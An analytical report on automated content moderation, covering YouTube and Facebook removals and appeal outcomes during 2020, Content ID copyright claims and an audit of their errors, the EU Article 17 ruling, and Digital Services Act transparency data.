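The first quarter was also an unusually low starting point, with removals about two million below normal according to WARC (2020). Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019. Removals in the second quarter of 2020 were 27% higher than that, compared with 87% higher than in the first quarter of 2020. These totals exclude videos that disappeared because YouTube closed a whole channel, which WARC counts at 51.5 million in the first quarter of 2020.

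Much of the increase came from the two areas where YouTube had lowered its standard of accuracy. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap, and removals for child safety doubled, to 3.8 million according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. On those figures, the two areas account for about half of the rise in removals. YouTube says that removals in these areas more than tripled, which would put their share nearer 60%. The removed videos included dares, challenges and other innocent videos that YouTube thought might endanger children.

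Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos that YouTube removed in the second quarter. That figure isn't the share of removals decided by software alone, although Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* interpreted the corresponding figure for late 2019 that way. The late 2019 figure was about 90%, even though YouTube normally sent flagged videos to reviewers then. The detection share therefore rose by only about five points while the way YouTube made decisions changed a great deal. The company's August post doesn't give the number of videos it removed without review.

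### How much worse the removals became

Appeals nearly doubled, but so did removals, so the appeal rate hardly changed. The rise in appeals is therefore poor evidence that YouTube's decisions got worse. The overturn rate doubled, which is better evidence.

The withheld strikes may explain part of the rise in the overturn rate. Users who really broke a rule have less reason to appeal when there is no strike to remove. If they stopped appealing, the overturn rate would rise even if YouTube's removals were as accurate as before. The figures give this some support, since unsuccessful appeals fell from about 2.0% of removals to 1.4%. But successful appeals doubled as a share of all removals, and a drop in hopeless appeals can't explain that. Either a larger share of removals were wrongful, or wronged users became more likely to appeal, or the staff who heard appeals became more lenient. The first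 seems most likely, because YouTube had predicted it.

In the first quarter, YouTube rejected about three appeals for every one it granted. In the second quarter, it rejected about as many as it granted. If wronged users were more likely to appeal than other users by the same factor in both quarters, and YouTube decided appeals equally well throughout, the odds that a removal was wrongful roughly tripled.

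The number of wrongful removals depends on how much more likely wronged users were to appeal than other users, which is unknown. If they were ten times as likely, about 3% of removals were wrongful in the first quarter (roughly 200,000 videos) and about 9% in the second (roughly 1 million). If they were equally likely, YouTube wrongly removed more than 5 million videos in the second quarter. The minimum for that quarter is the roughly 161,000 videos YouTube reinstated, less any reinstatements that did not correct a mistake.

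Even that minimum can't be assigned to a single quarter. Google's *Transparency Report* says that users have 30 days to appeal and that a reinstated video may have been removed in an earlier quarter. YouTube had warned of delays in March, so some of the second quarter's reinstatements probably followed appeals made in the first. Comparing these figures with late 2019 is even harder. Android Central reported 108,779 appeals and 23,471 reinstatements for the last quarter of that year, an overturn rate of 22%, but Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says that in June 2020 the company changed what it counted as an appeal and revised that quarter's reinstatements.

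MyJoyOnline reports that three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer. People may not bother to appeal the removal of a video that almost nobody has watched, so the true number could be far above the minimum. The number of channels that YouTube closed stayed at about 2 million. More than 90% of those closures were for spam, scams or misleading content, so the steady total is weak evidence that the promise about strikes kept ordinary users' channels open.

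In September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing more reviewers back. Barker and Murphy reported that a significant proportion of the additional videos removed had broken no rules. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) quotes Mohan as saying that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". He said that trained people were needed most for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. He described the drawback of relying on machines as a "slightly higher number of videos coming down", although removals had nearly doubled. The overturn rate eventually fell and was 15% in one later quarter, by Google's figures.

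### Facebook and Instagram

Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, contrasted YouTube's over-enforcement with Facebook's reported decision to err towards removing less. Facebook's figures are consistent with that decision for some rules but not for others.

| Posts acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
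| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | about 1.3 million | about 277,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | about 481,000 | 1.0 million |

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, explained why the numbers moved in opposite directions. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) wrote that for suicide and child exploitation, Facebook relied heavily on people to review posts and to improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), he said the material was too graphic for reviewers to view at home with other people around. He also said that automation could extend one reviewer's decision to many more posts, so with fewer reviewers the software had fewer decisions to copy.

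Hate speech removals grew because Facebook expanded its automation, improving detection in English and extending enforcement in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. When a French reporter on the press call asked whether people had posted more hate speech while stuck at home, as French campaign groups believed, Rosen attributed the increase to automation. He could not yet say how common hate speech was, because Facebook did not publish a measure of that until the following quarter.

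*Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) shows the Instagram figures for suicide and child nudity back at about their earlier levels. Facebook still had fewer reviewers than usual but was sending them the most sensitive posts first. A sharp fall followed by a full recovery is fairly good evidence that the shortage of reviewers caused the fall, though Facebook also improved its software in the meantime.

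The evidence is weaker for Facebook itself. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that Facebook acted on 5 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of the decline had happened by the end of March, when Facebook had been without its reviewers for only about two weeks, so something else must have caused a large part of it. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* shows that the company later restated some of its figures for this category.

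Fewer removals also don't prove that Facebook missed more violations, since people may have posted fewer. Facebook had stopped some of the measurements that would help to show whether they did. In the second quarter, it could not calculate how often users saw violent content or adult nudity, because it had prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring them.

### A policy under scarcity

The overturn rate doubled in 2020 when software replaced human reviewers, but this was not a fair test of machine accuracy against human accuracy. A fair test would require both to judge similar material by the same standard and to have their decisions checked in the same way, and almost none of these conditions were met.

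Lockdowns probably changed what and how much people uploaded, and the companies' removal figures don't include upload totals. More uploads would mean more wrongful removals even at an unchanged error rate. YouTube also lowered its standard for removal in two large areas, so it would have removed more harmless videos even with the same classifiers. Facebook was changing its classifiers at the same time.

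YouTube changed how it handled appeals at the same time. It first expected delays, then assigned extra staff, and it withheld strikes that would have given people a reason to complain. No quarter was entirely without reviewers. The new arrangement covered only about two weeks of the first quarter, and many reviewers were back at work, from home, during the second.

The figures measure the combined effect of a reviewer shortage and the company's response to it. They are still useful because a company that cuts its review staff today faces the same choice between removing less and letting software remove more on its own. YouTube could have kept its accuracy high by removing less, as it said itself. Before the pandemic, its software produced millions of false alarms each quarter, and reviewers caught them. The additional mistakes came from letting the software act on more of its flags without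 that check. Facebook's results show that the same shortage can increase removals under one rule and reduce them under another, depending on how much each rule's enforcement depends on human reviewers.

In a cleaner comparison, the software and the reviewers would separately judge the same random sample of flagged videos, and a more careful panel would settle their disagreements. YouTube could have run such a test before and after March 2020, since reviewers checked the software's flags in both periods, but its August post contains no such results.

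### Removals without an appeal

YouTube kept its appeals open and added staff to handle them. Facebook could not always offer appeals in the second quarter of 2020. Users could still report that they disagreed with a removal, and Rosen said on the press call that Facebook's teams looked at these responses "in aggregate" to find problems and restore posts.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, compared the second-quarter results with those of the first quarter. Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter. In the first quarter, it had removed about a million posts for child nudity and sexual exploitation and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second, it removed almost half a million and restored ten. At the first-quarter rate, it would have restored about 7,800. Total restorations of posts removed as terrorist content fell from 690 to 70, although removals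 fell by only about an eighth.

A quarter without appeals has no overturn rate, and the reversal bound falls close to zero. The restoration figures alone could therefore make Instagram look very accurate.

Facebook's figures for terrorist content complicate EFF's argument that appeals get posts restored. In the second quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 of the 8.7 million posts it had removed, or about 6%, and EFF itself says that none of these restorations was triggered by an appeal. In the first quarter, when appeals were available, Facebook restored 199,200 of 6.3 million, or about 3%. EFF nevertheless contrasts Instagram, where users could not appeal, with Facebook, where it says they could. A plausible explanation for the second-quarter figure is that Facebook found a few faults that had each affected many posts and reversed those removals in bulk. Studying complaints in aggregate is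 a good way to find such faults, but it is much less likely to get a single misclassified post restored.

### The breast cancer post

One such post reached the Oversight Board. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for Pink October, an international breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, labelled with words such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity detected the post, and Facebook's system removed it without human review. Facebook's rules expressly allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness, but according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the image.

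The user appealed to Facebook without success, and the Board could not establish that a person had looked at the appeal. Facebook noticed the mistake only after the Board took up the case, and restored the post in early December. It then argued that the Board had nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed, partly because the harm was irreversible, since the post had been missing during the campaign it was made for.

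Facebook also argued that it didn't matter whether a person or a machine had removed the post, and that the Board should look only at the outcome. The Board replied that software that handles context poorly removes too much. It added that the errors would mainly affect women, because the nudity rule treats female nipples differently from male ones. It accepted that fast automated removal may be necessary for child abuse images and for intimate images shared without consent, but said that Facebook should enforce its rules against those images directly instead of removing too much under its rule on adult nudity.

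The case can't show that the pandemic caused the removal, since a classifier might well have taken down the same post a year earlier. The shortage of reviewers is more directly relevant to the failed appeal. Facebook had said publicly that it could not always offer appeals, and that human reviewers would not see every appeal it did offer.

The Board asked Facebook to tell users when software had removed their posts and to let them appeal to a person. It also asked Facebook to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals and to publish, for each rule, the number of automated removals and the share that people later reversed.

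## Copyright matching systems

YouTube already publishes copyright figures much like those the Oversight Board wanted from Facebook. They cover Content ID, which YouTube launched in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued the company for $1 billion over infringing uploads. Content ID compares users' uploads with a bank of music and video files that copyright owners supply. The owners also choose in advance what happens to a video that matches, and decide the first complaint about it.

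### From reference file to claim

Suppose a cellist films herself playing a Bach suite and uploads the video to YouTube. Bach died in 1750, so the composition is in the public domain, and the cellist owns the rights in her own performance. A record label has released another cellist's recording of the same suite. It has given YouTube a copy, called a *reference file*, along with the title, the rights it owns and the countries where it owns them.

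YouTube's Content ID makes a digital fingerprint of a copyright holder's reference file and scans uploads for matches. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold et al., 2026) describes two stages. Content ID first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, which lets it detect cover versions. One video can attract several claims, for instance from a label that owns the recording and a publisher that owns the composition. Content ID can also wrongly match a cellist's own performance to a label's recording.

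According to YouTube, uncertain matches may wait for human review. Otherwise, Content ID automatically makes a claim and applies the record label's preset choice, which can vary by country. The label can block the video, run advertisements on it and collect the income, or leave it up and track its viewing figures. Automatic blocks and automatic claims to advertising income both happen without human review, but only blocks remove the video.

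YouTube gives few organizations direct access to its copyright matching system, mostly record labels, film studios, collecting societies and firms that manage rights for others. In 2025, 7,626 had access and 4,454 used it. Smaller musicians can use the system through a distributor, usually for a fee or a share of the income.

### Who decides a dispute

The cellist can dispute the claim, and her dispute goes to the label, which has 30 days to release or uphold the claim, according to Arnórsson and colleagues. If the label does nothing, the claim expires. If it upholds the claim, she can appeal, again to the label, which then has seven days to respond. To keep its claim after an appeal, the label must send YouTube a formal takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law on online copyright. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives her channel a copyright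 strike.

She can then send a counter-notice. The Act requires YouTube to restore the video within 10 to 14 business days unless the label sues her. Claimants sued in fewer than 1% of counter-notice cases in the first half of 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. If the label takes all the time it is allowed and the cellist replies at once, the whole process takes seven or eight weeks.

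The label that makes a claim judges both the dispute and the appeal, although it earns money from the claim. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* states that the company doesn't mediate copyright disputes, so a judge may be the first neutral person to consider who owns the music.

A claim affects one video and usually has no effect on the channel, while a strike counts against the account and follows only from a valid removal request. Users can eventually lose their channels over strikes, because US law protects YouTube from liability for its users' infringements only if it has a policy on repeat infringers. YouTube also warns on its help page that a claimant may answer an unjustified dispute with a removal request, so a user who disputes a claim to recover advertising income risks a strike.

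### What the dispute figures show

| Period | Content ID claims | Disputes | Share disputed | Resolved for the uploader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 723 million | 3.7 million | 0.51% | 60% |
| July–December 2023 | over 1 billion | over 4 million | 0.42% | over 65% |
| 2024 | over 2.2 billion | about 12 million | about 0.54% | over 65% |
| 2025 | about 2.5 billion | about 12.8 million | 0.51% | 67% |

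The 2021 counts come from Tubefilter, and the 2023 dispute figures come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed One Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in Six Months* (2024). Arnórsson and colleagues take the 2025 figures from YouTube's own report. The dispute totals for 2024 and 2025 are estimates, calculated by multiplying claims by the dispute rate. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives 22 million disputes for 2024, which is 1% of all claims, but YouTube said only that users disputed fewer than 1%.

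YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a sign that Content ID rarely makes mistakes. EFF disagrees, saying that the process confuses creators and that many accept a wrong claim because they fear losing their channel if they dispute it. In a study of 144 YouTube videos about copyright, Gray and a co-author describe "copyright gossip", the theories and strategies that creators share for limiting their risk. The study fits EFF's account but doesn't show how many creators with valid grounds for a dispute choose not to file one.

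Indifference could also explain much of the low rate. Someone who posts a wedding video and never expected to earn from it loses little when a label runs advertisements on it. People contest decisions more often when they lose the video. In the second half of 2022, uploaders sent counter-notices against over 4% of the removal requests made through YouTube's public web form, but disputed fewer than 1% of Content ID claims. Some of that gap reflects worse requests, because YouTube's reviewers judged that over 5% of the videos reported through the form were targets of likely false ownership claims. But whether uploaders complain evidently depends on the penalty too, so a rate of 0.5% can't be treated as an error rate.

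The high success rate also needs careful interpretation because YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant either releases the claim or fails to answer. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* questions whether a 30-day wait is a win. A large label may ignore a dispute over a video that earns a few cents, even if the label's claim was valid.

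Arnórsson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Berkowitz of 29 claims that ended in the uploader's favour. Claimants released 8 and let 21 expire. If the same split applied to the roughly 8.5 million disputes that uploaders won in 2025, claimants released about 2.3 million claims. That would be a rough minimum for wrong claims, since it treats every lapsed claim as valid, although it would include a few valid claims released out of goodwill. A sample of 29 is far too small to support this estimate. YouTube could replace it with an actual count by publishing releases and lapses separately.

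Few disputes reach the formal stage. In the first half of 2021, uploaders failed to win about 1.5 million disputes at the first step. Plagiarism Today reports that claimants sent 38,864 formal takedown notices after appeals, equal to about 2.6% of those disputes. The number of appeals would show whether few uploaders appealed, which would support EFF, or claimants usually gave up when uploaders did appeal, which would suggest that many of the upheld claims were weak.

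The 2024 report also separates automated claims from those that a rightsholder's staff made by hand. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones. Rightsholders use the manual tool for videos that Content ID did not match. These probably include more short excerpts and altered copies, where a good argument for lawful use is more likely, so the rates do not show that people make twice as many errors as software. The 6.9 million manual claims were only about 0.3% of the total, so automated claims still produced more than 99% of disputes.

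### Lost income and blocked videos

Rightsholders chose to monetize over 90% of Content ID claims in 2024, so a wrong claim usually leaves the video online but sends its income to someone else. By the end of that year, YouTube had paid rightsholders more than $12 billion through the system.

A successful dispute can repair this harm fairly well, because YouTube holds the video's advertising income during the dispute and then pays it to the winner. But it can't bring back the viewers a blocked video would have had that month. The cellist loses most if she never disputes the claim, since the label then keeps the income for as long as people watch the video.

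Blocking is still common in absolute terms. If rightsholders monetized just over 90% of 2.2 billion claims, then up to 220 million led to blocking or tracking. The share of monetized claims also overstates how many videos stay up. According to YouTube's help page, an active claim blocks any Short (YouTube's vertical video format) between one and three minutes long, even if the rightsholder chose to monetize or track it. YouTube began classifying new vertical videos of that length as Shorts in October 2024. If the cellist posts two minutes of Bach as a Short, a label's claim will block her video even if the label wanted only the advertising income.

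Rijo (2026) reported in August, in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, that YouTube's claims menu now lists claims about AI-generated likenesses of real people as well as copyright claims. Likeness claims block the video without a strike, and the uploader can't share revenue to avoid the block.

### When the match is right and the claim is wrong

A match can't show whether a copyright has expired, whether the uploader has a licence, or whether the law allows the use, as it may when a critic quotes a film or a parody keeps the original backing track. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that current filters can't meaningfully account for such exceptions, and that there are therefore probably more false positives than reported.

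The best test so far used private videos whose copyright status the researchers knew, so it did not depend on disputes. Bechtold, Arnórsson and Peukert report uploading several thousand of these videos in *Out of Tune?*, a public abstract from 2025. Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. The 2026 paper by Arnórsson and colleagues describes the same project in detail, but it is a preliminary draft and its figures may change.

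In the first test, the researchers uploaded 30-second extracts of 4,000 commercial recordings from Spotify, each with a blank screen. Content ID claimed 2,186 of them, or 55%, and identified the right work in 97.9% of those claims. The second test used 790 recordings of old classical music. The compositions were in the public domain, and the performers had released the recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone use them. YouTube's policy excludes such recordings from Content ID, so every claim was an error under that policy and also legally doubtful.

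Content ID made 417 claims on 359 of the 790. Of these claims, 93% named the correct composition, but every one identified the wrong recording. In the draft's example, the system mistakes a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for a 2010 recording by somebody else. The cellist's case involved the same kind of error. Classical music is unusually difficult for the software because many musicians play the same notes in much the same way, so the result is weak evidence about film clips or pop songs.

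The 45% is the false-positive rate for one kind of upload, and the share of all claims that are wrong could still be very low. Suppose people upload 10,000 videos with music, of which 9,900 use protected music and 100 use free classical recordings, and Content ID claims each group at the rates in the audit. It would make about 5,410 correct claims and 45 wrong ones. Fewer than 1% of the claims would be wrong, but nearly half of the videos with free music would be claimed. YouTube's low dispute rate could therefore be accurate even if Content ID works badly for classical musicians.

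Another test used music still under copyright in Europe, some of which is in the public domain in the United States. Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is in the US public domain but protected in the EU until 2045. His Fifth, from 1939, is protected in both. The researchers uploaded recordings of 630 compositions by 22 composers and checked which countries each copyright claim covered. Of 641 claims on works in the US public domain, 315 (49%) applied in the United States, compared with 62% of claims on works still protected there. When the comparison was limited to works by the same composer, the difference fell to less than ten percentage points.

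The researchers kept only claims that named the correct composition, so in these cases the match was right but the legal conclusion was wrong. Arnórsson and colleagues think rightsholders set the countries for a composer's whole catalogue instead of for each work. YouTube doesn't require rightsholders to enter a copyright's expiry date, so a claim that was once valid can continue until a user disputes it. The researchers had to estimate US copyright status from publication dates, an archive's notes and a language model, but the three methods gave broadly similar results.

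The audit didn't test quotation or parody. Measuring errors there would require lawyers to judge each upload, and they would often disagree.

### Faulty and fraudulent reference files

Some reference files should not be in the matching database even though their legal information looks consistent. YouTube lists typical examples, including a news broadcast that contains public-domain footage and a song built on a licensed beat. If two musicians buy a licence for the same beat and one submits the finished song as a reference, Content ID may claim the other's song.

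In an example from YouTube, a news channel submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover to Content ID. The system then made claims against other news channels and creators who had used the footage, and against NASA's own channel. YouTube says that a single bad file can affect thousands of videos. The cartoon mistakenly added to Meta's bank had a similar effect.

A fraudster can exploit the same weakness. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that in March someone calling themselves "Murphy Rider" uploaded several videos through Vydia, a music distributor. Although the videos never became public, Content ID used them to claim earlier videos by the folk singer Murphy Campbell, whose songs, including "In the Pines", are in the public domain. YouTube told her she was now sharing revenue with the copyright owners of her own recording of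 "Darling Corey". According to The Free Press, the uploads were AI-generated covers of her work. Vydia later banned the uploader and gave up the claims.

Campbell's videos were older than the reference files used to claim them, and YouTube had the upload dates of both. It could have used those dates to send the claims to a person, though dates alone can't settle ownership because pirates often post a song before its owner registers it. Content ID has a procedure for partners who submit conflicting claims to the same work, but it doesn't help a musician who has no reference file in the system. In the audit, Content ID claimed about 90% of recordings from major labels and 58% from independent ones at average popularity, which suggests that many independent musicians have no reference files.

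Fraud is often hard to tell from carelessness. One claimant made 81 of the 417 claims on free classical recordings, and Arnórsson and colleagues consider its pattern consistent with false assertions of copyright. One claim attributed a piece by Haydn to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945 and whose own compositions have been out of copyright in the EU since the start of 2016. The 2025 abstract attributes the wrong claims in general to "copyright trolls". The draft's numbers don't support that very well, because 295 of the 417 claims concerned recordings, and the draft explains those mainly by the software confusing one performance with another.

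People also make false ownership claims through formal takedown requests, which skip Content ID's dispute stages and bring an immediate strike. Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, had posted her own 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko", which drew 125,000 views in four years. In October 2026 she found that YouTube had removed it at the request of a company called Media Nov Records. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, reports that she sent two counter-notices. YouTube declined both, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the company, which did not answer.

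A counter-notice is supposed to force a claimant to sue or drop the claim, but here it did neither because YouTube never got past that stage. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* reports that the company asked Shokin for proof of ownership only after journalists contacted it. The company then withdrew its removal request, while insisting that it might still have rights, and YouTube restored the video.

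YouTube cites such abuse as its reason for keeping Content ID closed to most people. It says its reviewers found that over 6% of the videos reported through its public form in the second half of 2023 were the subject of likely false ownership claims, about ten times the rate for takedown tools with restricted access. Restricting access did not prevent the claim against Campbell, which came from someone who used Content ID through an approved intermediary.

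### The EU test for automated blocking

European law pushes platforms to use such filters and also limits what the filters may block. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to obtain a licence, to keep out works that rightsholders have identified, and to stop removed works from returning. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the last two duties, arguing that platforms could meet them only by screening every upload automatically, which would violate freedom of expression.

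In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the Court agreed that platforms with very large numbers of uploads have no realistic alternative to automatic filters, and that these filters restrict expression. It still upheld Article 17 because it found the directive's safeguards sufficient.

Its test is that a filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. One that may fail to do so, and may therefore block lawful material, is incompatible with freedom of expression. The Court drew several conditions from the directive:

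- Lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism, caricature, parody and pastiche, must remain available. This is a duty to achieve a result, whereas the duty to keep infringing works out requires only best efforts.
- Rightsholders must first give the platform the relevant and necessary information about their works.
- No one may require a platform to block an upload in advance if it would have to make its own legal assessment to know whether the upload is unlawful. Some infringing uploads will therefore stay online until the rightsholder sends a well-supported notice.
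- Users need a quick and effective complaint procedure in which a person reviews the decision to block, with access to an outside dispute body and the courts.

These conditions leave room for automatic blocking in clear cases, such as a complete copy of a new film. They leave much less room for automatically blocking a forty-second extract, because whether it is lawful depends on how the uploader uses it. The Court set no permissible error rate, so it is uncertain how many mistakes a filter can make and still distinguish "adequately" between lawful and unlawful content.

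The Court was reviewing the directive and did not rule on Content ID. A system that blocked free classical recordings as often as Content ID claimed them in the audit would be hard to defend under this test, but almost all the claimants in the audit chose to monetize, so the 45% is not a rate of wrongful blocking. The complaint procedure looks more vulnerable because the claimant answers first when a European user disputes a block, and a review by the party who asked for the block is probably not the human review that the directive requires.

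The ruling gives less help to people who lose only their income. *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* (Grosse Ruse-Khan, 2020) examines Article 17's protections for users in light of the move from blocking to monetization. The directive's firmest protection is that lawful uploads must stay available, and a monetized video does. The cellist can rely directly on that protection if the label blocks her Bach in Germany, but if the label leaves the video up and takes the advertising income, her main remedy is still a dispute that the label decides.

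## What mandatory reports show about automation and accuracy

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a copy of each statement of reasons in a public database and to publish periodic reports with moderation totals. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish these reports every six months.

The reports and the database describe the same decisions, so their numbers should agree. Until recently this was hard to check because every company laid out its reports differently. A common machine-readable template has applied since July 2025, and the first reports using it, which cover the second half of that year, were due in late February 2026. The template uses the same categories as the database, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to find mismatches. Platforms also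 use the template to report how accurate their automated systems are.

### How much is automated

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated.

Most of these statements probably concern goods for sale. The most common category is a catch-all for breaches of a platform's own terms, but the next two are unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information, both typical of online marketplaces. The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. At the same rate in 2026, they would account for about 17% of the total, and marketplaces and shopping services probably account for most of the rest. The 43% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often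 software alone removes a person's photograph.

The best evidence on social media comes from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which compares all 630 million statements with the platforms' first reports on the new template. In the statements, TikTok described 91% of its moderation as fully automated, Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated, and Pinterest marked 99% as partly automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, but it also recorded making practically all of them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

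If these labels are accurate, roughly a quarter to a third of the eight platforms' decisions were fully automated. But Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest filed nearly two-thirds of the statements, and all three describe extensive automation in their periodic reports. If software alone made most of the decisions those three platforms reported, the true share is well over half.

### Speed

Papaevangelou and Votta studied the database's early months, from 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024, and covered the same eight platforms. More than half of their 439 million statements came from TikTok. They recorded how each platform found the content and made its decision, which countries the decision covered, and the dates of the content and the decision.

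Platforms applied 99% of the decisions across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area (EEA). Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions that differed between countries. X claimed to decide everything by hand on the same day, which made its dates useless, so the detailed comparison of speed covers only TikTok and YouTube. Platforms usually took longer to act when people, rather than automated tools, had found the content. The median delay was more than 30 days for TikTok in France and more than 100 days for some groups of YouTube decisions.

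The charts compare delay with automated *detection*, so they are weaker evidence about automated decisions than they first appear. The delay also seems to run from the day the user posted the content. A post that a French viewer reports after four weeks would therefore show a long delay even if software removed it within a second of the report. Some of the country figures also need checking. An appendix table lists 434 million EEA-wide statements for TikTok, although TikTok filed only 235 million in total.

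In its periodic report, Pinterest describes very high levels of solely automated enforcement, yet the median age of the content it restricted in late 2025 was 372 days. Software can search a platform's whole archive, so automated enforcement may reach a post long after most people have stopped looking at it, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon.

### Facebook's two accounts of its own automation

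Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the platform's last before the new template, shows how much automation varies between rules. Its figures cover the EU from January to June 2025.

| Rule or action | Removals | Automated removals | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 2.7 million | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 291,000 | 77% |
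| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 453,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 199,000 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 76,000 | 11% |
| All ordinary posts | 23.8 million | 19.3 million | 81% |
| Accounts closed | 108.7 million | 105.4 million | 97% |

Spam makes up nearly half of the removed posts, and without it the automated share falls to about 66%. Reviewers made most decisions about threats and bullying, where the meaning of a remark depends on who says it to whom. The mother's paddling-pool photograph would fall under one of the two nudity rules, and software made most removals under both.

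Facebook closed more than four times as many accounts as it removed posts, and software closed almost all of those accounts. Meta lists 98% of the closures under "Account Integrity", which presumably covers mostly fake accounts. Some of these closures may result from rate limits, which involve neither matching nor prediction. Meta limits how fast an account can post or perform other actions to stop bots, so a person who does something unusually quickly could be mistaken for a bot.

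Meta also describes how it introduces a new tool. At first the tool only logs what it would have done, and reviewers check those hypothetical decisions against current material. Once the tool is live, Meta watches the number of removals and appeals and the share of appeals that succeed, and engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. This should catch a tool that fails badly, but a tool that has always made the same moderate number of mistakes would look normal.

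The labels on Facebook's statements don't show this automation. In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million statements and marked none as fully automated. Meta apparently uses "partially automated" for decisions that it counts as automated in its reports. When Trujillo and colleagues combined the partly and fully automated statements, Facebook's automated share came close to the one in its report. Meta may have a reason for its label, such as the human decisions that go into training the software. But a search of the database for accounts that Facebook closed without human review will find none, and the statement is no clearer to the user whose account was closed.

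### Statements that never reached the database

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the number of decisions in each source. Their comparison covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These actions make up most moderation.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
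| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The reports add up to about 794 million actions and the database to 625 million. The two sources match fairly well for Meta's two services and YouTube's advertising business, but for ordinary YouTube content, the database has fewer than one statement per hundred reported actions.

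Late filing explains part of the gap. TikTok's median filing delay was 17.6 days, so many of its December decisions would have reached the database in January. But 17.6 days is only about a tenth of the half-year, and TikTok's statements fell 35% short. X files statements only about illegal content, and almost all of its statements concern synthetic media. A researcher using the database to study how YouTube or X moderates ordinary posts would miss nearly everything the companies report doing.

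### What the accuracy figures measure

Under the template, platforms are asked to report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. The first three columns of figures below come from the platforms and were compiled by Trujillo and colleagues. The last column is calculated from those three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke a rule |
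|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
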